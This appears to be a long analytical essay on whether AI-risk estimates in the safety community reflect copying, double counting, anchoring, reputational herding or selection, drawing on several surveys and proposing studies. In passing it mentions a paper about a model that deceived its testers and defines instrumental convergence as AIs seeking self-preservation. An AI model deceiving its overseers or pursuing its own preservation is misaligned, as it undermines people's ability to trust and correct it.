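Suppose people who discuss AI risk only say 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and that ten of them start at 10%. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is 1.3 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each moves to 12.6% and rounds it to 10%. A listener hears ten people say "10%" and concludes that none of them has found much. If they had pooled their evidence, they would have reached about 60%. Whether people's answers do cluster on round values is a separate empirical question. If they do, rounding could conceal many small disagreements.

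Many of the signals people in the community send are actions rather than numbers. Suppose someone would leave her job to work on AI safety if she thought the risk was above 10%. Friends who see her leave can't tell whether her estimate is 11% or 60%, and the next person to consider leaving sees only how many have already gone. In a 1992 example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, a referee who hears that another journal has rejected a paper will lean towards rejecting it, and a third referee who hears of two rejections will lean further. A grant-maker who knows that two other funders have turned down an applicant is in the same situation, even if all three would have given quite different probabilities of success.

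Evidence also goes unseen when people don't publish their estimates. If five people think the risk is 2% and five think it is 30%, and only the worried ones find the subject worth writing about, a reader sees five estimates of 30% and none of the evidence the other five had. In principle, she could correct for this if she knew how many people had thought about the question and decided not to write.

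### One piece of evidence, counted several times

Exact reports help only if the listener knows who had heard whom. Dan can recover Bob's clue from Bob's number because he knows that Bob had already heard Ann. In a community where people talk at conferences and over lunch, he usually wouldn't know that, and he could easily count Ann's clue twice.

Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan all start at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Ann finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, so her odds become 4 to 19, and she says 17%. Bob and Carol have found no evidence but trust Ann, so they say 17% too. Dan hears three people say 17%. He concludes that each of them found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, and multiplies his odds by 4 three times. That gives 64 to 19, or 77%.

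Dan should be at 17%, because there is only one piece of evidence and he has counted it three times. Eve then hears all four estimates and makes the same mistake. She treats Dan's 77% as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 64, which together with the other three estimates takes her to 99.5%. These errors occur even though everyone honestly reported an exact probability.

Double counting can also make estimates too low. If Ann had found equally strong evidence against catastrophe, she would have said about 1.3%, and Dan would have ended below 0.1%. Double counting makes people too confident in whatever direction the original evidence pointed, so a group's extreme estimates alone don't show which way its members were biased.

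Dan's error would be smaller if he averaged. Three answers of 17% average to 17%, which is correct. But suppose Frank, who looked into the question separately, tells him 1%. If Dan knew that Bob and Carol were copying Ann, he would average two opinions and get about 9%. If he thinks he has four opinions, he gets about 13%, because he counts Ann's estimate three times and Frank's once. Double counting therefore skews an average only when someone disagrees.

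Dan's calculation is harder when the people who listened to Ann also have evidence of their own. Suppose Bob and Carol each heard Ann and then found separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Both now say 30%. All the evidence together has a likelihood ratio of 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, which would put Dan at 46%. If he treats the three statements as separate, he multiplies 4 × 8 × 8 and gets 93%. He should instead multiply Bob's ratio by Carol's and divide by Ann's, because both of theirs already include hers. Given what Bob and Carol said, a higher figure from Ann should therefore make Dan less worried. Economists call this anti-imitation, and people don't do it naturally.

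*Naive Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) models people who each believe that everyone ahead of them acted on private information alone. Choices can be arbitrarily fine-grained, so the classic cascade can't form, but people can still become nearly certain of something false because the earliest clues are counted again at every step. This seems to describe what could go wrong with p(doom) much better than the 1992 cascade model does.

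An earlier paper by Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel (2003) describes "persuasion bias", the failure to allow for repetition when people keep talking to one another. Suppose Ann tells Bob 17%, Bob adopts it, and a month later he tells Ann that he thinks it's about 17%. If she has forgotten that he got the figure from her, she may count him as a second source and move to 46%. People whom others hear often also gain influence out of proportion to what they know. Someone who posts about AI risk every week would move her readers more than someone equally well informed who wrote one report.

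Experiments suggest that people do make this mistake, which is usually called *correlation neglect*. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) reviews several tests. Enke and Zimmermann found it common even in simple settings where sources overlapped mechanically. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker found that people came closer to the rational answer when each person could see all the earlier choices. In a more complicated network, the naive model fitted more of the choices, and there was little anti-imitation.

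How much people see of each other matters too. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) found that people gained twice as much accuracy from watching others in a sparse network as in a dense one. The safety community is a dense network, in which people read the same forums and often know each other's figures, and its members rarely know who learned what from whom. Both features suggest that members learn less from each other's estimates than they could. But the experiment used laboratory puzzles with answers the experimenter knew, so nobody can tell from it how large the effect would be on a question like AI catastrophe.

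### Clarke's ten people and Kokotajlo's long timelines

Two claims about the safety community rest on this kind of reasoning, and both concern AI timelines.

In October 2022, Clarke suspected that knowledge about timelines came from the same ten or so people. He thought that few of those who report timelines had formed independent impressions, and that "everyone is updating on everyone else's views as if they were independent impressions", which would be double counting. He worried partly that this makes people hold their dates too firmly. Someone who thinks ten people have separately arrived at 2040 will hardly change her estimate when an eleventh says 2060, but she might move it halfway to 2060 if she knew that all ten were repeating one report.

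Clarke also suggested that the community might think it had more or less settled the question simply because members kept hearing the same answer, and that small groups who talk mostly to each other might converge on similar dates for no good reason. He added that this convergence could be useful if it meant that different groups did serious work on different assumptions. He suspected that p(doom) discussions would also benefit from people being clearer about whom they defer to, but he mentioned this only in passing and offered no evidence.

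In the comments, Gaensbauer reported that he had spent the past year asking people where their timelines came from. Most didn't answer. Some gave the answer Dan would give, that they had "just heard a lot of people saying this". Gaensbauer thought this was worse than not answering.

Clarke's survey only partly supports him, since respondents often named their own view and drew on more sources than he had expected. It also traced influence back only one step, so it couldn't show whom the people respondents named had followed. Emrik hoped the survey would turn up "deference cycles", in which people defer to each other in a loop, but the published tally of names couldn't have revealed one.

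In his forum disagreement with another member over Cotra's median, Kokotajlo wrote that information cascades were one of the main reasons people's timelines were as long as they were. He thought timelines would be shorter on average without them, at least in the community. He based this partly on the 2021 poll of his own readers.

He also argued that people who expected powerful AI within 15 years often didn't say so in public, or were evasive about their reasons, because they feared that spreading the arguments could be dangerous. They also faced more social disapproval, he said, because the broader public found short timelines stranger than long ones. If that's right, anyone who formed her view from public statements would have seen too few short timelines and then passed on a date that was too late.

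Kokotajlo's opponent also worried about cascades, but in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo had said that reasonable medians ran from about 2 to 40 years away, and that people who said 50 or more were rare among timelines experts and "pretty silly". His opponent answered that the most comprehensive investigation had put the median at 35 years, with a 35% chance of more than 50, and that surveys of machine-learning experts gave longer timelines still. He worried that people were treating short timelines as the consensus when hardly anyone had published a solid defence of them. Newcomers could adopt the dates because others stated them confidently.

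Kokotajlo and his opponent could both be right about different people. Kokotajlo was talking about what happens when a community defers to a cautious public record, and his opponent was talking about a circle where short timelines are the norm. Neither described a cascade in the strict sense. Kokotajlo's case depends on some people keeping quiet, and his opponent's depends on listeners mistaking confidence for evidence.

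Clarke's claim would be easier to check. Researchers could ask a sample of people where their dates came from, then ask the people they named, and so on until each chain ended. If most chains ended at about ten people, he would be right about the sources. That alone wouldn't show double counting, because people might know that they were all repeating Cotra. To test for double counting, researchers could show people three estimates and tell only half of them that all three came from one report. If both halves changed their own estimates by the same amount, they would be counting one source three times. The same test would work for p(doom), without agreement on the right figure.

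A cascade is harder to establish, since people can all give the same answer without being in one. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, asked participants for their beliefs as well as watching their choices. People in a herd all choose alike, but a strong enough private clue would still have changed somebody's choice, whereas in a cascade no clue would have. A similar study of AI estimates would collect people's figures before they hear anyone else's, and again after a year in the community. If the later figures bore no relation to the earlier ones, people would be ignoring what they had worked out for themselves.

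Testing Kokotajlo's claim also requires that comparison, using responses from people who stay quiet in public and people who never read his post. An anonymous survey of a random sample could show whether deferring lengthens timelines on average, but not whether the longer timelines were wrong.

History gives weaker evidence than either kind of survey because the safety community has only one history to study. In a well-known experiment described in a 2021 literature review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, researchers ran several separate copies of a music download site, and the songs that became popular in one copy were often different from those that became popular in another. That's good evidence that early choices mattered more than the songs did. Nobody can rerun the safety community's history with Cotra's report published five years later or Yudkowsky's essays never written.

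The fragility of cascades offers a partial substitute. If a cascade is holding estimates in place, a small piece of public news should be able to shift many people at once. The release of GPT-4 in 2023 is a poor test of this because it was big news and would have moved people's timelines whether or not they had been copying each other.

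## Telling copying apart from other causes of agreement

In 2020 someone asked Ben Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, whether everyone in effective altruism had simply deferred to everyone else on AI risk. Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that something had gone wrong in how people formed their beliefs, but he wasn't sure what. He remembered a strong feeling a few years earlier that the risk was very high and that powerful AI would probably come soon. People had wondered whether to start a doctorate in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they finished.

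Widespread deference could produce a mood like that, but so could several processes in which nobody defers, and each would affect people's estimates differently.

### Shared evidence

Two researchers who have never met may raise their p(doom) in the same month without copying each other. Both may have read the same paper, such as one about a model that deceived its testers.

The gap between two researchers' estimates helps to distinguish copying from a response to the same paper. Suppose one researcher starts at 2% and the other at 20%, and both think the paper's findings are three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their odds triple, which takes them to 5.8% and 43%. They are now further apart in percentage points, and the second researcher's odds are still about 12 times the first's. If both had instead moved halfway toward a famous researcher's 10%, the first would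 have risen to 6% and the second fallen to 15%, leaving them closer together.

People who start with different evidence and share all of it will also end up with closer estimates, without taking anyone's number on trust. So a shrinking gap between estimates suggests copying only if people exchanged figures without reasons, and people in the safety community usually exchange both.

### A number seen first

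In a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. This effect, in which a number seen beforehand shifts a later estimate toward it, is called anchoring.

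A student who reads "10%" in a headline and then has to give her own p(doom) might start from 10%, adjust upward until the number feels reasonable, and stop at 15%. Without the headline, she might have said 30%. She may sincerely believe she rejected the headline's figure. A written probability may be especially influential because, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out, people are used to probabilities that come from some grounded method and give a guess more credit when it has a number attached.

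Writers can anchor their readers without meaning to. In 2016 Karnofsky gave a timeline estimate of "at least 10%" for the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later cited both this estimate and 80,000 Hours' range of 1% to 10% as cases where readers would fix on the lowest number.

Anchoring, unlike deference, shouldn't depend on who supplied the number. If people move their estimates as far toward a 10% they know a computer picked at random as toward Hinton's 10%, they aren't deferring to Hinton.

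### Looking competent

People may also state a figure they don't quite believe because it is safer for their reputation. In "Herd Behavior and Investment" (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers who want to seem skilled. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which ones are skilled. Skilled managers tend to notice the same things because they are responding to real information, while unskilled managers are responding to noise. Agreement is therefore a sign of skill, so a manager can seem skilled by copying others.

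Suppose Ann and then Bob say whether the risk from AI is high or low. Half of all experts are skilled. Skilled experts all get the same clue, which is right 80% of the time, and an unskilled expert's clue is a coin toss. Listeners assume that both speakers report their clues honestly. Before Bob speaks, they think he is 50% likely to be skilled, and afterwards they think this:

| What Bob does | He turns out right | He turns out wrong | Nobody finds out |
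|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Ann | 65% | 46% | 60% |
| Disagrees with Ann | 53% | 13% | 33% |

Bob's reputation falls by four percentage points if he is wrong alongside Ann and by 37 if he is wrong alone. Scharfstein and Stein call this "sharing the blame". If Bob's clue contradicts Ann's, he should think high and low equally likely, so he can expect a reputation of about 56% if he agrees with her and 33% if he disagrees. He would have to be about 88% sure of his own view before disagreeing gave him a better expected reputation.

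Only the last column fits p(doom), and in that column disagreement is never rewarded. Fund managers who went against the crowd at least get credit if the returns show they were right. Someone with an unusually high p(doom) can't, because if they were right, nobody would be left to give them credit. However, the model assumes that skilled people notice the same things. If they tend to notice different things, agreement is a much weaker sign of skill.

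The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen described the opposite incentive in "The Strategy of Professional Forecasting" (2006). If only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, forecasters exaggerate. Suppose everybody expects economic growth of about 3%, and one forecaster's honest estimate is 3.2%. She may announce 3.5%, because she would have many rivals if growth were near 3% and hardly any if it were 3.5%. Nobody awards a prize for the best p(doom), but attention may create a similar incentive, since a researcher who says 95% or zero might get more of it than the tenth to say 10%.

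Ottaviani and Sørensen considered forecasters who want to look well informed. If their audience takes forecasts at face value, these forecasters slant them toward what everyone already expects. Once the audience allows for this, the forecasts become vague instead of slanted.

Some speakers care more about what their listeners do than about their own reputation. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) reviews the economics of this case, which starts with a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. If an expert wants listeners to act differently from how they would with full information, the expert can credibly tell them only which of a few broad ranges the truth lies in. In the simplest version, every p(doom) from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, and the expert wants listeners to be 10 percentage points more worried than the facts warrant. The expert can then convey only "below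 30%" or "above 30%", because listeners would rightly discount anything more precise. Advocates with quite different private estimates could therefore all send one of these two messages without copying each other.

Fear of looking foolish narrows the range of estimates people state, while a wish to stand out widens it, so the two effects could roughly cancel. Either motive would still make people's signed answers differ from their anonymous ones, whereas sincerely adopting someone else's view would not.

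### Who publishes

Some members of the safety community say social pressure pushes estimates down. In May 2021 Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk, and their answers were higher than most public p(doom) estimates. A commenter on the results suggested that people avoid giving high numbers in public so as not to seem weird. The commenter had noticed unintentionally giving uncharacteristically low probabilities about timelines in two conversations with people likely to find high ones off-putting. In an August 2020 survey about catastrophe, the same person felt uneasy about giving 65% to things that reputable effective altruists would probably put at 10%, but did so anyway.

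Another participant objected that if people hide high estimates in public, anonymous surveys should give higher figures than signed statements, yet three earlier anonymous surveys had lower averages than Bensinger's. The commenter replied that less expert respondents may defer to the apparent expert consensus, which would be too low if experts understate their worries in public. That's possible, but an explanation that also fits lower anonymous estimates is hard to test.

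Bensinger offered an explanation that relies much less on fear. Few people publish estimates, so chance matters a lot. If the first person to publish happens to be an optimist, that may encourage other optimists to speak and discourage pessimists, and the effect could build up. He also thought that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank. Others might keep quiet for fear of causing a panic.

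Under this explanation, published estimates cluster even though nobody has changed their mind, and people who defer to them are relying on a one-sided sample. Before Bensinger released his survey results, forum users forecast them in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. One user gave about a 4% chance, marked as an all-things-considered belief, that too little technical safety research would leave the future drastically worse than it could have been. The same user expected the survey's median to be 6%, but it was 20%. If the user's 4% took other people's views into account, those views were probably much milder than the ones specialists held in private.

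One forecast is weak evidence, and only 44 of about 117 people answered Bensinger's survey. The most worried may have been the most likely to reply, especially since they knew he worked at MIRI. People also disagree about the direction of the pressure. A more recent forum commenter described massive social pressure within effective altruism to take AI risk seriously. Both accounts could be accurate if people give lower estimates to outsiders and higher ones to each other.

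### Who stays

A community can also come to agree because people who disagree leave. The title of Philip Trammell's 2019 post, "But have they engaged with the arguments?", is a common reply to sceptics of AI risk. Trammell, an economist, argued that people who find the first arguments unconvincing usually don't go on to study the rest, so those who know the arguments best will mostly accept them, whether or not the arguments are good.

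Suppose 1,000 people start with a p(doom) of 5% and hear three worthless arguments in turn. After each one, a random half of the listeners triple their odds and the other half cut theirs to a third. Anyone whose estimate falls loses interest and leaves. After three arguments, 125 people remain, all at 59%, and none of them has heard anyone else's estimate. If all 1,000 had heard all three arguments, their average would have been about 13%.

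Members of the community apply the same reasoning to surveys. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a report on the February 2026 poll of summit attendees, noted that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. People who worry about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared quoting such surveys to citing the many theists among philosophers of religion as evidence that most philosophers believe in God.

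Wider surveys may have a milder version of the problem. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2023, and half of the respondents gave AI a 5% or greater chance of causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 people invited but declined after reading the questions, because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the risk.

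AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and that even if everyone who stopped early had been among the least worried, the medians would still be 5%. That addresses people who gave up partway, but Dietterich never started. If another 10 sceptics had refused as he did for every 100 respondents, the true median would sit at the 45th percentile of the answers, which was still 5% for the second of the extinction questions. However, only about 17% of those invited responded, so nearly 490 people didn't answer for every 100 who did, and nobody knows how many of them shared Dietterich's objection.

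One forum commenter argued that the true risk isn't necessarily lower than safety researchers think, even if they joined the field because their estimates were high. If people's estimates differ only by chance, those who joined for this reason probably overestimated the risk, and the obvious correction is to lower their estimates. But some people may be better than others at spotting danger early, and if the risk really is high, they would join first and be more accurate than everyone else.

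If selection rather than copying caused the agreement, members' estimates would already have been high when they joined and would have barely changed since. The people who left would have low estimates. A survey of current members can't show either pattern.

### The reflection problem

Even a large difference between the average estimates of two organisations can't establish that colleagues influence each other. The economist Charles Manski explained why in 1993 and called it the reflection problem. A person and their mirror image move together, and someone who didn't know how mirrors work couldn't tell from watching whether the image caused the movement or copied it.

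Suppose the staff of organisation A have read an average of two alarming papers each and have an average p(doom) of 10%. At organisation B the averages are eight papers and 40%. Suppose also that each person's estimate is a fixed number of percentage points per paper she has read, plus some fraction of her group's average. If *d* is the number of points per paper, *x* the average number of papers read and *b* the fraction, the group's average is *dx* / (1 − *b*). All three accounts below fit both organisations exactly:

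| Points per paper (*d*) | Weight on colleagues' average (*b*) | Average at A | Average at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10% | 40% |

In the first account, nobody gives colleagues' estimates any weight, whereas in the last, those estimates make up four fifths of the average person's own.

Individual answers help somewhat. If a person at B who has read one more paper than her neighbour gives an estimate 2.5 points higher, the first and last accounts are wrong. But people also tell each other about papers. If each paper a person reads adds 2.5 points to her estimate, each extra paper in the average number her colleagues have read adds another 2.5 because they explain it at lunch, and nobody is influenced by anyone else's estimate, the answers will be the same as under the second account. So the data can't show whether people pass on arguments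 or conclusions, which is the distinction that matters for deference.

There may also be no influence of either kind. B might hire people who were already worried, or its staff might work with more capable models than A's staff do. Influence may still be detectable despite Manski's problem, but a researcher needs more than a record of who believes what at one time.

### Tests from finance and polling

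Researchers elsewhere have looked for herding in the figures alone. Guedj and Bouchaud (2018), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, studied predictions of company profits from 1987 to 2004. They compared how much analysts disagreed with each other about a company and how far the average forecast was from the profit it later reported. If the analysts had worked independently, Guedj and Bouchaud reasoned, the disagreement should have been about as large as the error. It was much smaller. They call the error divided by the disagreement the "herding ratio":

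| Companies | Herding ratio |
|---|---|
| European Union | about 7 |
| Large US companies in the S&P index | about 10 |
| United Kingdom and Japan | about 20 |
| All US companies | about 40 |

They put the overall gap at five to ten times, so the figures are approximate. Although the analysts largely agreed, their forecasts a year ahead were only about as good as assuming that profits would stay the same. Their disagreement was still somewhat informative, with a correlation of 0.46 between it and the size of their errors.

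Guedj and Bouchaud conclude that only copying can explain the gap, which seems too strong. If ten analysts read the same accounts and the company's main factory then burns down, all ten will be wrong by about the same amount, even if they have never spoken. They reply, in effect, that information poor enough to cause such large errors should have led honest analysts to different conclusions. This is plausible for many companies, but the ratio alone can't distinguish copying from an event nobody could have foreseen.

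Opinion polls allow a cleaner test, which the election forecaster Nate Silver has used on American polls. A poll of 1,000 people in a tied race has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from sampling alone, so fewer than half of such polls should come within one point of the true figure. If 20 of them all do, the probability of that happening by luck is about 3 in 10 million, and it is reasonable to suspect that pollsters adjusted their results or held back outliers. Weighting respondents by how they voted last time also makes polls more alike, so that explanation has to be ruled out too.

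Neither test works for p(doom). The herding ratio needs an outcome, and AI catastrophe hasn't happened. Waiting wouldn't help much, because there will be only one outcome, and reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be compatible with estimates of both 5% and 30%. Researchers could check timelines this way if people agreed on which system counted as AGI, but they would have only one outcome, whereas Guedj and Bouchaud had thousands.

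The polling test requires knowing how far apart independent results should be. Statistical theory gives the expected spread for random samples of voters, but a p(doom) isn't a sample of anything. Nobody knows how much two careful people who had never heard each other's views would differ about AI catastrophe. If ten people all say 10%, they might be herding, or independent thinkers might agree that closely.

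### Data that would separate the explanations

The missing baseline has to come from people themselves, before they hear anybody's number. Researchers could get it by running the before-and-after study that aaron_mai proposed on newcomers who are just starting a course or a job in AI safety, with one definition and one time limit for everyone. If only a random half saw that Hinton says 10%, the explanations would predict different results:

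| Cause of agreement | Private estimates on arrival | Effect of seeing "Hinton says 10%" |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Spread out | Moves people toward 10%, more than an unknown person's figure would |
| Anchoring | Spread out | Moves people toward 10%, as much as a random number would |
| Fear for reputation | Spread out | Moves signed answers but not anonymous ones |
| Shared evidence | Alike among people who have read the same things | Little |
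| Selection | Alike among those who go on to stay | Little |

The design would need many people. Estimates in the February 2026 poll of summit attendees had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much spread, researchers who compared only the final estimates would need roughly 370 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a five-point shift. If they also had everyone's first estimate, and first and second estimates had a correlation of 0.9, they would need about 75 in each half. That total of about 150 is still more than three times the 44 people who answered Bensinger's survey.

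An experiment like this measures the effect of hearing a number within an hour, while people in the safety community hear each other's numbers for years. To study that longer exposure, researchers would need dated records in which people write down each change to their estimate, what prompted it and whose figures they had recently heard. Hubinger's statement in September 2026 would have been a good occasion, because its figure of "above 10%" reached a large audience within days. Records from August and October could have shown whether people who started below 10% and people who started above it moved toward that figure. The comparison would have been rough because there was plenty of other AI news that month, but both groups saw the same news. If the lower group's estimates rose and the higher group's fell, the news alone would be a poor explanation.

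Such records have to start early. Each time p(doom) figures make the headlines, it gets harder to find newcomers who haven't already heard one.

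## How closely the estimates cluster

Two anonymous surveys of largely the same organisations, run within a year of each other, produced very different estimates of p(doom). If the safety community had settled on a shared figure, both surveys should have found about the same number, with most answers close to it.

### Two surveys nine months apart

In August 2020, Clarke and his colleagues wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They gave their probability that AI would at some point cause an existential catastrophe, which Clarke's team defined as extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The median was 10% and the mean 23%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%.

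Bensinger's May 2021 survey had 44 respondents. It asked how likely it was that the future would have drastically less value than it could have had because of (1) too little technical safety research, or (2) AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, with means of about 30% and 40%. The answers Bensinger quoted for the second question ranged from 2% to 96%.

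Clarke's definition was broader because it included misuse of AI and wars that AI made worse, so anyone who answered both surveys consistently should have given Clarke the higher figure. But the median in Clarke's survey was a third of the median for misalignment in Bensinger's.

Chance is a poor explanation for the 17-point difference between the two samples' means. If both samples had come at random from one population with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, as in the February 2026 poll of summit attendees, their means would differ by more than nine points only about one time in twenty.

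The mix of respondents explains part of the gap between the two surveys. Among people who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in Clarke's, and MIRI staff gave much higher figures than anyone else. Without those five, Bensinger's mean falls from 40% to about 35%. Some of the 17 people who didn't name an employer may also have worked at MIRI, so a stricter comparison keeps only the 22 who named another employer. Their mean was 28%, fairly close to Clarke's 23%, but their median was 26%, still well above Clarke's 10%.

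Wording probably explains some of the rest. People may have read Clarke's "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite his definition, whereas Bensinger's "drastically less" value sounds more likely. Bensinger would count losing 10% of the future's potential as a catastrophe, while others thought most of it had to be lost. One of his respondents answered 50% to the misalignment question but added that the answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading.

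Clarke's survey also offered a fixed list of answers, with many more low options than high ones. It was longer and went to several smaller institutes that Bensinger left out, while Bensinger included OpenAI and DeepMind. Bensinger's respondents knew who was asking, and some had probably followed the forum argument that led him to run the survey, in which he had made clear that he thought the risk was high. Either could have raised their estimates. Because the surveys differed in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

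A newcomer in 2021 could have cited a survey showing that the field put the risk at 10%, or one showing 30%. So there was no well-known community figure that everyone repeated regardless of how the question was asked, but people may still have copied those around them.

Clarke's survey also asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to give the probability that it had happened through each of five scenarios, such as a single hostile superintelligence or a war between humans, or through some "other" route. The median probabilities for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, but individual answers varied widely. 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could therefore have been worried about quite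 different events.

The hostile superintelligence scenario came from Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky and had received far more scrutiny than the others, yet 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for it since their first year in the field. This is mild evidence against wholesale copying of the field's best-known writers, though people can reject a writer's scenario and still keep his overall estimate of catastrophe.

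### One figure or several local ones

Bensinger's results on the misalignment question varied a good deal by employer:

| Respondents | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Named another employer | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| Named no employer | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone | 44 | 40% | 30% |

OpenAI's staff, whom the table counts under "another employer", had a mean of about 21% and a median of 26%.

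Only five people from MIRI responded, but their answers must have been close to each other and far from everybody else's. If the published figures are exact, the five answers add up to 400. The middle answer was 70, and the top two can't add up to more than 200, so the bottom two must add up to at least 130. Neither can be above 70, so none of the five said less than 60%. Five people drawn at random from all 44 respondents would hardly ever all answer 60% or more.

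Another group clustered at a lower figure, with five respondents answering 10%, or very close to it, to both questions. Four of the five worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. That may be partly because 10% is a popular number, but it is also what we would expect if colleagues there shared a figure.

These groups are too small to show why colleagues agree. Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, and up to 12 of them either didn't respond or didn't name their employer. Selection could also explain the agreement, since people who found Yudkowsky's arguments weak were unlikely to apply to work there.

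In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, the forum user who had expected a low overall median correctly predicted that MIRI staff would give higher estimates than others on the research question, but guessed much too low for both groups. The user guessed a mean of 40% for MIRI and 7% for everyone else. The actual figures were 70% for MIRI and about 19% for people who named other employers.

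### The camps since 2021

The "tool" and "agent" views in Field's 2025 survey could be two such camps on a larger scale, though Field didn't ask respondents for probabilities. Field calls the views distinct worldviews because respondents' answers were correlated. For instance, people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI.

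Correlations like these could also arise if the experts were spread evenly from relaxed to very worried, so they don't establish that the experts form two separate groups. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with almost any goal would seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

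The safety researchers do look like a cluster, but one with even fewer people than the sample suggests. Field published their average scores on nine statements, and all nine are multiples of one seventh, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements. On whether people can always turn off badly behaved AIs, they averaged 1.29, where 1 means strong disagreement, so at least five of the seven must have strongly disagreed. Academics averaged 2.93. Most of the sample's safety researchers came from one fellowship, so these answers may reflect the fellowship more than safety researchers in general.

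The poll of summit attendees in February 2026 appears to be the only published survey of the safety community's p(doom) since 2021. Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports 59 answers, with a median of 25%, a mean of 34%, and a range of 5% to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%. The most common answers were in the twenties, but a second cluster fell at 50% and above, including nine answers of 70% or more.

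Someone at 14% and someone at 50% would have very different views of the danger, which the median of 25% doesn't show. The second cluster might be a group with its own shared estimate, as MIRI was in 2021, but the published results don't include people's employers.

The same attendees agreed much more about timelines. When asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of AGI, the middle half gave answers between 2031 and 2036. One commenter read a chart from the 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers as showing that the middle half of answers about full automation ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. The definitions differ, and AI progressed a lot between the two surveys, but the commenter thought most of the gap came from asking different people.

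Attendees agreed more closely about dates than about the risk of catastrophe. Those who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. If attendees were copying each other's dates, they were copying each other's risk estimates much less.

One commenter thought even this poll was an echo chamber. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by some of the most central figures, polled them, and reported the results as the views of leaders in the field. He guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another commenter listed groups that think differently, including MIRI, academic machine learning, the campaign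 group PauseAI and Anthropic, and an attendee said about half of those groups were decently represented. Estimates in the community therefore probably vary more than the poll found.

Groups outside AI safety can also have their own typical estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports estimates collected from a Harvard audience before the event began. The mean was 50.5%, and the median answer was in the 40–60% band. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked a nearly identical question and had a median answer of 5%. The comparison is loose because the Harvard question added that AI progress would continue "unimpeded" and was asked more than two years later. But the audience hadn't yet heard the speakers, so much of the gap probably reflects who chose to come.

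### What members think other members think

Someone who defers to the community's view has to know what it is, and members often get it wrong. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) gives results for about 125 alignment researchers recruited through posts on the two main forums. The company asked about timelines, not p(doom). Most respondents didn't expect AGI within five years but thought most other alignment researchers did.

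Suppose a researcher expects AGI in 12 years, believes her colleagues expect it in four, and moves her estimate halfway toward theirs, to eight. If her colleagues also expect it in 12 years, she has moved away from both her own judgement and theirs. If enough people do this and then share their new estimates, they could create the consensus they had imagined.

The respondents predicted quite accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising. They did worse on timelines, perhaps because people with short timelines write about them more. AE Studio found a similar error among about 250 effective altruists, who expected their community to rate AI risk and other existential risks as the most promising causes. On average, the effective altruists surveyed preferred global health and animal welfare.

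Bensinger also overestimated how much researchers agreed. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a catastrophe from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In his 2021 survey, 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58%) did. The forum user who predicted the survey's results guessed too low, so members' errors don't all run in the same direction.

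A commenter on Bensinger's results suggested that future surveys ask for both an independent impression and an all-things-considered view, and predicted that the latter would be closer together. Comparing the two would measure how much deference narrows the spread. Neither the summit poll nor any other published survey of p(doom) in the community seems to have asked for both.

### What happens when people see each other's figures

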